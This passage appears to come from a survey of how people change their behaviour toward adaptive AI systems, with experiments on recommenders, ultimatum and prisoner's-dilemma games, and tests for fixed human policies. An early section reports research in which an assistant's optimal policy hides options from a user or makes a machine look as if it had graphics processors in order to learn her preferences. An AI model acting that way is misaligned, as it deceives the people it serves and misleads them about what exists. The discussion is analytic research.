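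In some settings, expecting to be taught also brings a large benefit. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games where a robot that expects to be taught can work out the goal in a single step. In these games, some actions are equally good for the task, so a literal robot learns nothing from which of them the person picks, and this limits its accuracy. A teacher can use that choice as a signal. Lazarski and Fisac support the theory with a simple block-building example. The benefit still depends on the person signalling in the way the robot expects, an assumption that failed for many participants in the grid experiment.

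Laidlaw and colleagues similarly warn that, in assistance games generally, an assistant may do badly with real people if it doesn't understand how they communicate.

### People who take things at face value

So far the person has been able to see everything that matters. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistants that know things the person doesn't, and can affect what she sees. They separate two ways in which she can be naive:

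- she *observes naively* if she takes what she sees at face value, as though the assistant had not interfered with it;
- she *acts naively* if, whenever her choice has no effect on the state of the world, she takes the option with the best immediate reward, and never a worse one just to tell the assistant something.

Naive observation does not always leave a person worse off. In one example, she wants to install some software and asks for a list of the available versions. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of her system, and it has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. She picks from the rest and the installation works, whether or not she knows that the list has been filtered. If she knows, she also learns which versions are compatible, but if she doesn't, she may believe that the hidden versions don't exist, which could matter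 the next time she needs one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything for the pair to do as well as possible.

Acting naively causes a different problem, because it can keep the assistant from learning what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of the ordinary processor. Both of today's machines have ordinary processors, so if she acts naively she picks her preferred brand. The assistant then learns nothing about her stronger preference, which it will need later when it has to choose between the two kinds of machine for her. Its best response to a naive person is to make one of today's machines look as if it had graphics processors and see which she picks.

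A strategic person could make this unnecessary. She might choose the first machine if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she doesn't, regardless of brand. But she would sometimes end up with the brand she likes less, and the assistant would have to know the convention. Emmons and colleagues consider such a convention implausible, and prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies has either a person who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes with what she sees.

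The dilemma disappears if the two can send each other messages freely. There is then always an optimal pair in which the person is naive in both senses and the assistant doesn't interfere with her observations. She can say what she prefers instead of encoding it in her choices. In practice, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, messages take time, people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other, and an assistant that asked before each of its many decisions would be tiresome to use.

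## How people behave when they know an AI is adapting to them

The film fan who skipped comedies and the paperclip maker who taught a robot were invented examples. Real people may not notice that an AI is learning from them, or may notice and not care. When they do change their behaviour, they aren't always planning ahead. Someone who rejects a stingy offer from an AI may be trying to get better offers later, but she may also be acting on principle or out of habit.

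A person might reject stingy offers from an AI that learns from her because she is planning ahead, out of habit, or because she is following a social norm about fairness. Designers need to know which, because the explanations predict different behavior. If she is planning, she will go back to accepting stingy offers once the AI stops learning from her. If it is a habit, she would keep rejecting them for some time after that. If she is following a fairness norm, she may keep rejecting them even when this costs her money both now and later.

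### Likes on a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people online to use it for two five-minute sessions, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in the instructions they read.

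Before the first session, half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music the general public likes. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no information about how it learned.

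People who read that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues describe this as 1.9 times as many, although those two averages give 1.8. Compared with people who got no information, the first group liked or disliked 2.9 more songs and the second 3.0 fewer. The information about likes therefore raised use of the like and dislike buttons by roughly a third, rather than nearly doubling it.

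People responded differently to the same random songs depending on what they believed about the algorithm, which is good evidence against the exogeneity assumption but weaker evidence of planning. If people pressed the buttons to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. People who expected no recommendations may have wanted to help the study or carried over habits from services such as Spotify.

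The promise of recommendations also had its own effect, which planning explains more convincingly. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and clicked on the player's other controls 6.9 more times. Skipping quickly through songs gives up some enjoyment now to show the algorithm more of one's tastes. Cen and colleagues also argue that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, since the instructions never mentioned those other controls. But the two descriptions of the study differed in more than the promised reward. One described an algorithm that would study the participant personally, which may have made people more active regardless of the reward.

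People were worse at signaling through listening time. Those who read that it mattered did not listen longer or shorter on average. Their listening times varied somewhat more from song to song, as they would if people lingered on songs they wanted more of, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What people do outside the laboratory

The experiment ended with a question about whether participants ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. Some described behaving much like the film fan. One person avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked, to keep similar artists from filling their feed. Another wanted to hear bands similar to Blink-182, so during the experiment they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others kept several YouTube accounts or used private browsing to protect their recommendations.

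Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent as clear strategising, 28 per cent as no strategising and 25 per cent as unclear. These figures are rough, since the 47 per cent average has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave two examples of strategising, which may have prompted people to say they did the same. Even so, more than a quarter said they did not strategise, and some of them said they preferred to be honest about their tastes.

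People can also train an AI to do things its designers did not want. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations with users. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recount that users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and that Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours. Those users took advantage of how Tay learned, but presumably not to get better service from it later. A model that treats people as customers trying to improve their own recommendations would not have predicted this.

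### Giving up money to train a fair AI

Treiman and colleagues studied the ultimatum game, where rejecting a proposed split leaves both players with nothing. In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected significantly more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) and treated fair offers much as the others did.

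A planner might well reject unfair offers too. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. If every size of offer came up equally often, rejecting all the unfair ones cost five cents on average. The later session paid 15 per cent, so a participant would earn another 45 cents from an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2. Anyone who thought their choices would affect the AI that much could therefore expect to earn more overall by rejecting unfair offers.

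The second experiment tested this explanation by adding a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group also accepted fewer unfair offers, although its members had nothing to gain. They may have been planning on other people's behalf, or the mention of training may have made them think about fairness. They may also have felt watched. At least in the first experiment, the training group, unlike the control group, saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the offer would train an AI.

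*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern in five experiments, whether or not participants could benefit from the AI they trained. When the researchers invited people to play again and told them their choices would not train an AI, those who had trained one earlier kept up their changed behaviour. A planner would have stopped, because rejecting an offer still cost money but no longer taught the AI anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual, though people might also have changed their minds about which offers were acceptable.

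Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis. In it, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and might just have followed a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

In those experiments, rejecting a low offer was both the fair-minded response and a good way to train an AI that would make offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated the two by having participants train an AI that would respond to offers instead. Some participants would make offers to that AI themselves in a later session. If one of them is offered $2 out of $10 and accepts, she gets $2 now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so she might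 keep $8 when it is her turn to propose. If she rejects the offer, she gets nothing now and trains the AI to reject the same offer from her later.

Over three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more in the long run. This is the best evidence in these studies that a norm can outweigh planning. A strategic AI that assumed people maximise their long-run earnings would have wrongly predicted that participants would accept low offers, even though it took their response to training into account.

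### Repeated games against a language model

In the music and ultimatum experiments, the songs and offers did not depend on what people had done earlier in the session. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that did react. Of their 234 participants, 180 played against the language model GPT-5.2 and 54 played against each other, and everyone knew which kind of opponent they had. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none.

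GPT-5.2 saw the history of the current game, but the researchers wiped its memory before the next one. It could therefore retaliate within a game but not learn about a person over the whole session. Its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat.

People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not chat with the AI, 84 per cent when they chatted once before each game, and 85 per cent when they chatted before every round. Some of the increase with chat could reflect differences between students, because the sessions without chat took place in Birmingham and those where people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points.

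Chat changed people's behaviour from the first round of each game, before the AI had made a move in that game. Without chat, 50 to 65 per cent of people cooperated in the first round, depending on the game. With chat before every round, 85 to 93 per cent did. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating in both conditions, but after chatting people had a different idea of what it would do, or had promised it something. A model that predicts people's choices only from the AI's past moves would miss this effect.

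Both planning and norms could explain why chat worked. If people learned from the chat that the AI would cooperate as long as they did, they had a selfish reason to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an expected 150 points per game, compared with 105 for always defecting. But people may also have cooperated because they had said they would. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier research in which group discussion reduced defection largely because people kept their commitments.

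Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of six strategies best explained people's choices. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

| Estimated share of people (per cent) | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
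|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Punish for two rounds | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |
| Share of rounds that help to tell cooperative strategies apart | 47 | 16 | 16 | 29 |

The first column suggests that many people failed to plan ahead. Four in ten seem to have defected throughout against an AI that would have rewarded them for cooperating. They played the way the AI did against tit-for-tat in the first worked example. But some people did learn. Without chat, both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three.

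The last two columns compare play against an AI with play against a human when people could chat before every round. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a human, but its estimated share against the AI was zero, and unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy there. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. However, only the fall in tit-for-tat is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.001, compared with p = 0.06 for the rise in unconditional cooperation).

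The bottom row of the table gives another reason for caution. Until somebody defects, every strategy except "always defect" makes the same choice, so only rounds after a defection can distinguish between them. In the games where people chatted with the AI, fewer than one in six rounds were those rounds. An AI trained on these games would have little evidence about how people respond to betrayal.

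The paper also claims that participants carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, but we can learn little from this about whether people follow through, because most of the threats must have come from GPT-5.2. The figure is based on 108 threats made by people and the AI in games with chat before every round. In that condition, people made threats in 1.6 per cent of 849 cases, or about 14.

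### How many steps ahead people think

A person who wants to steer an adaptive opponent has to consider how her move will change what it expects. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns credits by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer doesn't.

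An employee can play this game by tracking how often the employer has inspected, which is fictitious play. She can also use her own moves to influence the employer. If she shirks now, the employer will expect more shirking and is more likely to inspect, so she should work next time. In the study, 122 people played 150 rounds as the employee against an algorithm that adapted to them. Forty-nine of them had brain damage, but they earned about as much as the others. Participants believed the employer was another person, so the experiment tests whether people can influence an adaptive opponent, not how they feel about playing an AI.

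Hsieh and colleagues compared several models of how people chose. The model in which people consider their influence on the employer fitted best, but only slightly. Its average score was 306.3, against 307.4 for simple trial-and-error learning and 308.4 for fictitious play (lower is better). A difference of a point or two is too small to show which model is right for any one person. People who gave more weight to their influence earned more (the correlation was 0.52), as the researchers had intended when they designed the algorithm. So some people think about how their moves will change the opponent's expectations, but a designer could predict the average participant's choices almost as well without assuming this.

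The guessing game shows how the number of reasoning steps can depend on the opponent. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the Nash equilibrium.

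*Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a laboratory experiment in which the same people played a game of this type against other people and against language models. They picked significantly lower numbers against the language models, mainly because more of them chose zero. Most of this shift came from people good at strategic reasoning. Those who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be cooperative. The experiment shows that people may change their strategy because of what they believe about an AI before it has done anything, although the game doesn't involve an AI that adapts to anyone.

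Thinking one step ahead is enough to profit from some adaptive algorithms, as it was in the inspection game, but it would not be enough to exploit a no-regret learner over 1,000 rounds. People can also miss much simpler opportunities. In the extortion experiment, some did not cooperate even though cooperating would have earned them more.

### Playing against an AI only once

Several studies found that people treat a cooperative AI worse than a cooperative person. Most of this evidence comes from one-shot games, where the AI has no chance to respond, so it can't show how people would treat an AI they expected to meet again.

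*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each participant played a single round of either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, in which the first player relies on the second to share the gains. Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a person, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not about exploiting a machine, whereas people in Japan felt much the same about either. The difference in behaviour fits a difference in norms, and planning for later rounds can't explain it because each participant played only one.

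Some people exploit an AI even when another person loses money as a result. In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played one-shot games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other participant, who still received the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49 per cent of the time when ChatGPT was deciding and 56 per cent when the other person was. In a trust game, 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT and 74 per cent trusted the person.

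People's willingness to cooperate with an AI also depends on how it behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports experiments in which 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. AI agents that acted fairly overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. Making an AI more generous therefore won't necessarily lead people to cooperate with it.

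### What makes people respond

People can respond deliberately to an AI that is learning from them only if they know it is doing so, and a notice may not be enough to tell them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let participants in an ultimatum game choose whether their decisions would train an AI, and whether to read about how the training would work. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the explanation. People who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because reading was optional, those who did so may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation changed behaviour about as much as a brief one.

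Dvorak and colleagues found something similar when they hid whether ChatGPT or a person had made a decision. Participants expected others to hand decisions over to ChatGPT, and others did so 41 per cent of the time, but participants still played as they would with a person. In the same games, they became less cooperative and less trusting when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding.

People's beliefs about the AI's aims can also affect how they behave. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Russo, Duradoni and Guazzini, in which people offered more money to an AI when they knew it was trying to maximise its profits than when it acted at random. This is sensible because an offer can influence a profit-seeking partner but not a random one. People can pick up such beliefs without using the system. For example, Cen and colleagues mention public tutorials on how to "train" a social media feed.

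People are also more likely to act strategically when they have something to gain. In the music-player trial, the promise of recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to like or dislike 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for people who used them less. Age predicted the response less well. People over 35 changed their likes, dislikes and other clicks at least as much as younger people did, while younger people were more likely to respond by skipping songs. Cen and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to settings with higher stakes, such as labour marketplaces, where drivers whose income depends on an app have a much stronger reason to work out how it learns than someone listening to random songs for ten minutes.

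People can respond to an AI's adaptation without knowing how it works if the AI reacts quickly and they can see the result. Participants in the experiments by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden could see it by watching a bar on the screen. Users of a recommender system that takes weeks to respond, and mixes their clicks with those of millions of others, get no such feedback, so they would have to learn about the adaptation by reading or from other users.

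A company's log may therefore mix users who change their behaviour in response to its AI with users who do not. If the company treats them as one fixed policy, its estimate will be an average that may describe neither group. That average can also change when the AI has not, for example after a news story explains how the algorithm works. If the company then promises to stop training on people's behaviour, users who had changed theirs may keep acting the new way, as people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game did.

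## How to test whether a person's policy is fixed

A company can check whether its users respond to its AI's policy, because the fixed-human model makes a prediction that could turn out false. Suppose a person faces a situation *s* after a history *h*. If her policy is fixed, she takes an action *a* with the same probability under any two policies, π and π′, that the AI might follow:

P(a | s, h, π) = P(a | s, h, π′).

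A test of whether a person's policy is fixed has to compare their actions in matching situations. If a new algorithm offers drivers better fares, they will accept more trips even if their policies haven't changed.

The history *h* should contain only what the AI's model of the person uses. For example, a reactive rule based on the last three offers predicts the same response whenever those three offers were the same, so *h* should contain only those offers. If *h* included everything a driver had ever seen or heard, even a driver who planned every move around the algorithm would pass the test.

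### Why accurate forecasts are not enough

An AI can predict people very well under its present policy and still be wrong about how they would act under another. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, about the models that economists used to compare government policies. The models were good at short-term forecasting, but economists also used the same equations to simulate new policies, which assumed that people would keep the same decision rules. Lucas objected that people's rules depend on what they expect, and that a new policy changes what they should expect.

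One of his examples is a consumer who spends in proportion to her long-run income, which she estimates from her past income. Suppose she spends all of that long-run income and has a discount factor of 0.95. His formula implies that she immediately spends 64 cents of an extra dollar if lasting changes in her income have typically been as large as temporary ones, but only 14 cents if they have been a tenth as large. A government that measured the first figure and then began handing out one-off bonuses would overestimate how much people spend once they learn that the extra money doesn't last, even if its original measurement was perfect.

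Lucas also explains why regular refitting hides the problem. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to match recent errors, which helped with the next forecast, partly because people's rules were changing slowly. But the adjustments didn't show them how those rules would change under an untried policy. An AI that refits its model of users every night has the same weakness. A company has to vary its policy to learn whether people respond to it.

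### Comparing two versions of the AI

The basic test has four steps:

1. Assign people at random to two versions of the AI's policy.
2. Give both groups some identical test offers, each after the same recent history.
3. Compare how the groups respond to those offers.
4. Repeat the comparison after people have had time to learn how their version behaves.

Suppose a ride-hailing app assigns 400 drivers to each of two versions of its offer system. Version A gives a driver a better offer after she declines a trip, while version B ignores what she declines. The two versions soon produce different offers, so the app occasionally suspends both and sends every driver the same three routine offers, followed by a test offer of $9 for a twenty-minute trip.

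On the first day the groups should respond alike, unless drivers have already heard about the versions. Three months later, 40 per cent of drivers under version A accept the test offer, compared with 50 per cent under version B. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.035,

so z = 0.10/0.035, or about 2.9. If the version made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 17 percentage points, so the app has good evidence of an effect but only a rough idea of its size.

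This counts against a model in which drivers respond only to the current offer and the last three, but it doesn't show that drivers are planning. Drivers under version A may have got used to better fares, so $9 now looks poor to them. Drivers in different groups may also talk to each other, which could shrink the gap. The app could prevent some of this by assigning whole cities to each version, but it would then have to treat each city, rather than each driver, as one independent unit.

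### Why each person counts once

If each driver gets twenty test offers, the 16,000 responses are not independent, because each driver supplies twenty of them. Treating them as independent would make the standard error appear to fall from 0.035 to 0.008, and a gap of only 3 points would then have a z of about 3.8.

But a driver who declines one $9 trip will probably decline the next one too. If the correlation between two responses from the same driver is 0.5, twenty responses carry about as much information as two independent ones. The true standard error is then about 0.025, so z for the 3-point gap is only 1.2. In the extreme case, 10,000 responses from an app with one driver in each group could show only that the two drivers have different preferences.

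A simple solution is to compare one number per driver, such as the share of test offers she accepted. Chasnov and colleagues did this in their cursor experiments. They reduced the 1,200 readings of a participant's position from a 20-second trial to a median, and their statistical tests used 20 people as the sample.

### Changing what people believe about the AI

Another way to keep people's histories comparable is to give everyone the same AI and change only what they are told about it. Cen and colleagues did this with a music player that played random songs to everyone. If the songs had depended on earlier clicks, the researchers could not have separated people's response to the algorithm from their response to different music.

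In their model, a strategic user plans over *T* rounds based on her beliefs about the algorithm, and with *T* = 1 she behaves like a naive user. We can therefore test whether behaviour changes with beliefs about the algorithm and with how much of the future is at stake. Testing both together also lets us check whether the information matters most to people who expect to benefit from using it. The music trial did not clearly pass this more demanding check.

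Cen and colleagues waited until after a first listening session to tell people how the algorithm learned, so they could use that session as a baseline for measuring the effect of the information. They had no such baseline for the promise of recommendations, because it came before the first session and might already have changed how people behaved in it.

This design shows how people respond to a description of an algorithm, but not whether they would have worked out what the description told them by using the algorithm, as they would have to on most platforms.

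### Making a small change to the AI's policy

The AI can also change its policy slightly and measure how far the person moves. Dividing the change in the person's action by the change in the machine's gave Chasnov and colleagues' machine its conjecture, and the same ratio can serve as a test:

(h′ − h)/(m′ − m).

If the person's actions don't depend on the machine's, this ratio is zero. If she follows a fixed reactive rule, such as h = a + bm, the ratio is always *b*. An experimenter can therefore test for a fixed rule by making the small change around several machine policies and checking whether the ratio stays the same.

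In the game, the machine follows m = Lh and then adds a small constant. If the person best-responds each time, the ratio is (7L − 5)/(5L − 15).

| Slope of the machine's rule, L | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 1.35 | −0.54 |

She follows the machine's number up or down when the machine holds it constant (L = 0), but moves the opposite way when the machine copies her (L = 1), so no single fixed line can describe her behaviour. In the experiment, the machine's estimates stayed close to these predictions as its slope changed from 1, though this could have happened without participants planning ahead.

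If the machine changes *m* only slightly, measurement error can hide the person's response. Suppose the machine raises a constant *m* by 0.1, and each measurement of *h* has a random error of about 0.05. The ratio of the change in *h* to the change in *m* then has an error of about 0.7, twice the 0.33 being estimated. Averaging over 20 people reduces the error to 0.16. A larger change in *m* would also reduce it, but might measure a different response if people react differently to large changes.

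### Telling strategy from practice, fatigue and politeness

Behaviour can change over time for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI's policy.

| Other cause | A sign of it |
|---|---|
| Practice | People get faster and make fewer mistakes under every version of the AI |
| Fatigue | People get slower or more careless late in a session and recover after a break |
| Drifting tastes | People's choices also change where the AI can't see them |
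| Wish to please the researchers | People change what the instructions mention, even when it can't affect their own future |

In a randomised test, fatigue, practice and changing tastes usually affect both groups equally, so they can't explain a gap between the groups. They can still mislead the test if one version of the AI is more tiring, gives people more practice or changes their tastes. They are a bigger problem for a company that compares behaviour before and after a change.

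Some precautions are easy to add to an experiment. In their first experiment, Chasnov and colleagues swapped left and right at random between trials, so that participants couldn't just return to a spot they remembered. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) describes a design for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which half the sessions run the conditions in reverse order, so that practice doesn't always favour the same condition.

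A wish to please the researchers is harder to rule out. Cen and colleagues argue that it can't explain their results, partly because people who read that listening time mattered used the like and dislike buttons less, even though their instructions didn't mention the buttons. But someone who wanted to be helpful might also have inferred that the buttons mattered less. Cen and colleagues also point out that older and younger people responded differently to the promise of recommendations, but people may have different ideas of how to be helpful. Their better argument is that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and so had little chance of guessing what the researchers were comparing.

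A more direct check is to remove a driver's incentive to influence future fares. The app could promise to ignore her choices for a day, or tell her which round is the last. If she then starts accepting low fares, she had probably been refusing them to get better offers later.

Zheng and colleagues report figures from a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó that varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 9 per cent of the time when they knew there would be no further round, 27 per cent when there was a 50 per cent chance of another, and 38 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. A game with a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, but when people knew a game would last exactly four rounds, they cooperated only 21 per cent of the time. Practice and fatigue would not easily explain the difference between 38 and 21 per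 cent, since both kinds of game had the same expected length.

The check is less informative when the behaviour continues, because people can keep acting in a way they adopted strategically even after the reason for it is gone. The behaviour did continue among people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game.

### How long a test should run

Drivers can't respond to a policy from experience until they have noticed its effects. Suppose that declining a trip under version A raises the chance that the next offer is a good one from 40 to 60 per cent. Even a driver who knew the 40 per cent figure would have to decline about 24 trips before the improvement reached two standard errors. If she declines two a week, that takes twelve weeks. A two-week trial would probably find no difference between the groups, and the company might wrongly conclude that drivers don't respond.

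The AI's retraining schedule can make the test even longer. If the model is retrained once a month, what a driver does in the first two weeks won't affect it until the next retraining. The company can avoid the wait by telling drivers about the policy, but then it learns only how informed drivers respond.

### Testing on simulated people

Companies often try out new algorithms on simulated users first. A simulator programmed to respond only to the present offer and recent history, regardless of the AI's policy, will pass the invariance test, but this is not evidence about real users. Simulated users are more useful for checking the test itself. A company can create some that respond to the AI's policy and some that do not, and see whether its analysis distinguishes them.

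Language models look more promising because they can read a description of an algorithm and respond to it, but in one test they barely responded to the chance of another round. Zheng and colleagues gave six models the same prisoner's dilemma games that people had played. The models cooperated 38 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was 75 per cent, the same rate as people, but also 38 per cent when it was 50 per cent and 33 per cent when it was zero. A researcher who compared them with people only in the first condition would have thought them excellent substitutes.

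The models behind the average also differed widely, with Claude 3.5 cooperating in nearly every round of these games and DeepSeek-R1 in almost none. Cooperation also depended on how the same game was described. The models cooperated 33 per cent of the time when told that the chance of another round was zero, but 16 per cent when told that the game would last one round. People cooperated about equally often in both cases (9 and 10 per cent). A wording effect as large as the models' could easily hide the 10-point gap in the ride-hailing example.

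The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some later ones match people better on some measures. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on 144 games in which each player has two options. In games with two equilibria, several models coordinated on one of them in 17 to 33 per cent of pairings, while GPT-OSS did so in 44 to 56 per cent, close to the human range of 47 to 53 per cent. GPT-OSS is therefore a better stand-in for people in those games, but this doesn't establish that it would change its behaviour as people do when the other player's policy changes.

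The evidence is mixed on how well language models detect and respond to an opponent's strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) finds that models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma noticed a change in their opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but were worse than people at adapting to changes in the environment. In rock-paper-scissors, Zheng and colleagues found that people beat two simple programs, while the models beat one and lost to the other.

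Some studies compare language models only with theory. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, such as loan applications, on where to put their effort. On average, the advice raised people's scores about as much as the theoretical best response did, though it spread effort more evenly. This agreement can't confirm that real applicants behave either way, and Xie and colleagues leave a comparison with human subjects to later work. The results are more directly relevant if applicants take a chatbot's advice, because the advice then influences how they respond.

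Running a language model many times doesn't solve the sample-size problem either. A thousand runs of one model are closer to a thousand responses from one person than to responses from a thousand people.

### What to conclude when the test finds no difference

Suppose the two groups of drivers differ by only 2 points. With 400 in each group, the confidence interval runs from about −5 to +9 points, so drivers may still be responding quite strongly. A test of this size would miss a true gap of 5 points about 70% of the time.

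To claim that drivers' policies are fixed for practical purposes, the company should decide beforehand the largest gap that would be harmless and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 3 points either way, it needs more than 2,100 drivers in each group, even if the observed gap is zero.

A larger sample won't reveal an effect if people's responses cancel out. If half the drivers become 10 percentage points more likely to accept and the other half 10 points less likely, the average doesn't move. Comparing groups chosen in advance, such as new and experienced drivers, may reveal the difference. Cen and colleagues point out that habits from other services can also hide an effect, because the control group may strategise too.

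If the company finds no difference between versions A and B, it also learns little about how drivers would respond to a version C that rewards them in some other way. A difference between two versions can refute the fixed-human model, but to rely on the model for a new version, the company has to assume that drivers will treat that version like the ones it has tested.

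## Modelling the person's response: the methods and what each requires

If the ride-hailing app finds that its drivers respond to its policy, it has options besides building a more elaborate model of them. It could keep refitting the simple model, announce a policy and let drivers adapt to it, limit how much anyone can gain by outwitting it, or remove their reasons for trying. Some of these methods require detailed knowledge of how a person learns, while others require none but usually reduce the AI's payoff.

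### Refitting the fixed model

Refitting needs only recent data. It works if people react weakly, so that each change in the model causes a smaller change in their behaviour, which causes a still smaller change in the next model. In a game where each side sets one number, suppose the AI's best reply moves by *a* when the person's number moves by 1, and the person's best reply moves by *b* when the AI's number moves by 1. If she settles before every refit, each refit multiplies the AI's distance from the resting point by *ab*. In the cursor game *ab* is 1/3, so the AI soon settles too. If *ab* were −1.2, each refit would put the AI on the other side of the resting point and 20 per cent farther away.

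The convergence proof by Perdomo and colleagues does not apply if a tiny change in the algorithm makes strategic people switch to a completely different policy, as can happen in the model by Cen and colleagues.

When interests conflict, a model can also remain out of date however often it is refitted. Suppose a transport company sends its ticket inspectors to whichever of two tram lines had more fare-dodging last month. The dodgers move to the other line, so the model is always a month behind. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has the same structure. When Foerster and colleagues had pairs of naive learners play it repeatedly, the learners never settled on the equilibrium, in which both play heads half the time. The tram company would do better to divide its inspectors between the lines at random and keep that division fixed.

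### Committing first

A fixed random division of inspectors is a commitment. To choose a good one, the AI predicts the person's best response to each policy it might adopt, then adopts the policy that does best given that response. It therefore has to know what the person wants. Cen and colleagues warn that this is hard to estimate in settings like social media, where users differ, the platform can't see much of what affects them, and the number of possible feeds is enormous.

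If the AI knows the person's payoffs, it can secure roughly the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues' theorem about a person leading a no-regret AI also holds with the roles reversed, provided that the person's regret per round shrinks over time. As before, the leader, now the AI, adjusts its policy so that the response it wants is the person's best one by some margin. The number of unwanted responses is then at most her total regret divided by that margin. If her regret over 1,000 rounds is 20 points, a margin of 0.05 allows up to 400 unwanted responses and a margin of 0.2 allows up to 100. But a larger margin usually moves the AI further from its ideal policy.

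A commitment influences people only if they can see it or learn it from experience, and expect it to last. In the cursor game, the rule that brought the machine's cost to zero worked because the machine followed it even when another reply would have lowered its cost. A company that may retrain its model at any time can't promise that the model will keep following a rule. The company could publish the rule, write it into a contract or fix the date of the next change in advance, but each of these makes it harder to correct a mistake about what people want.

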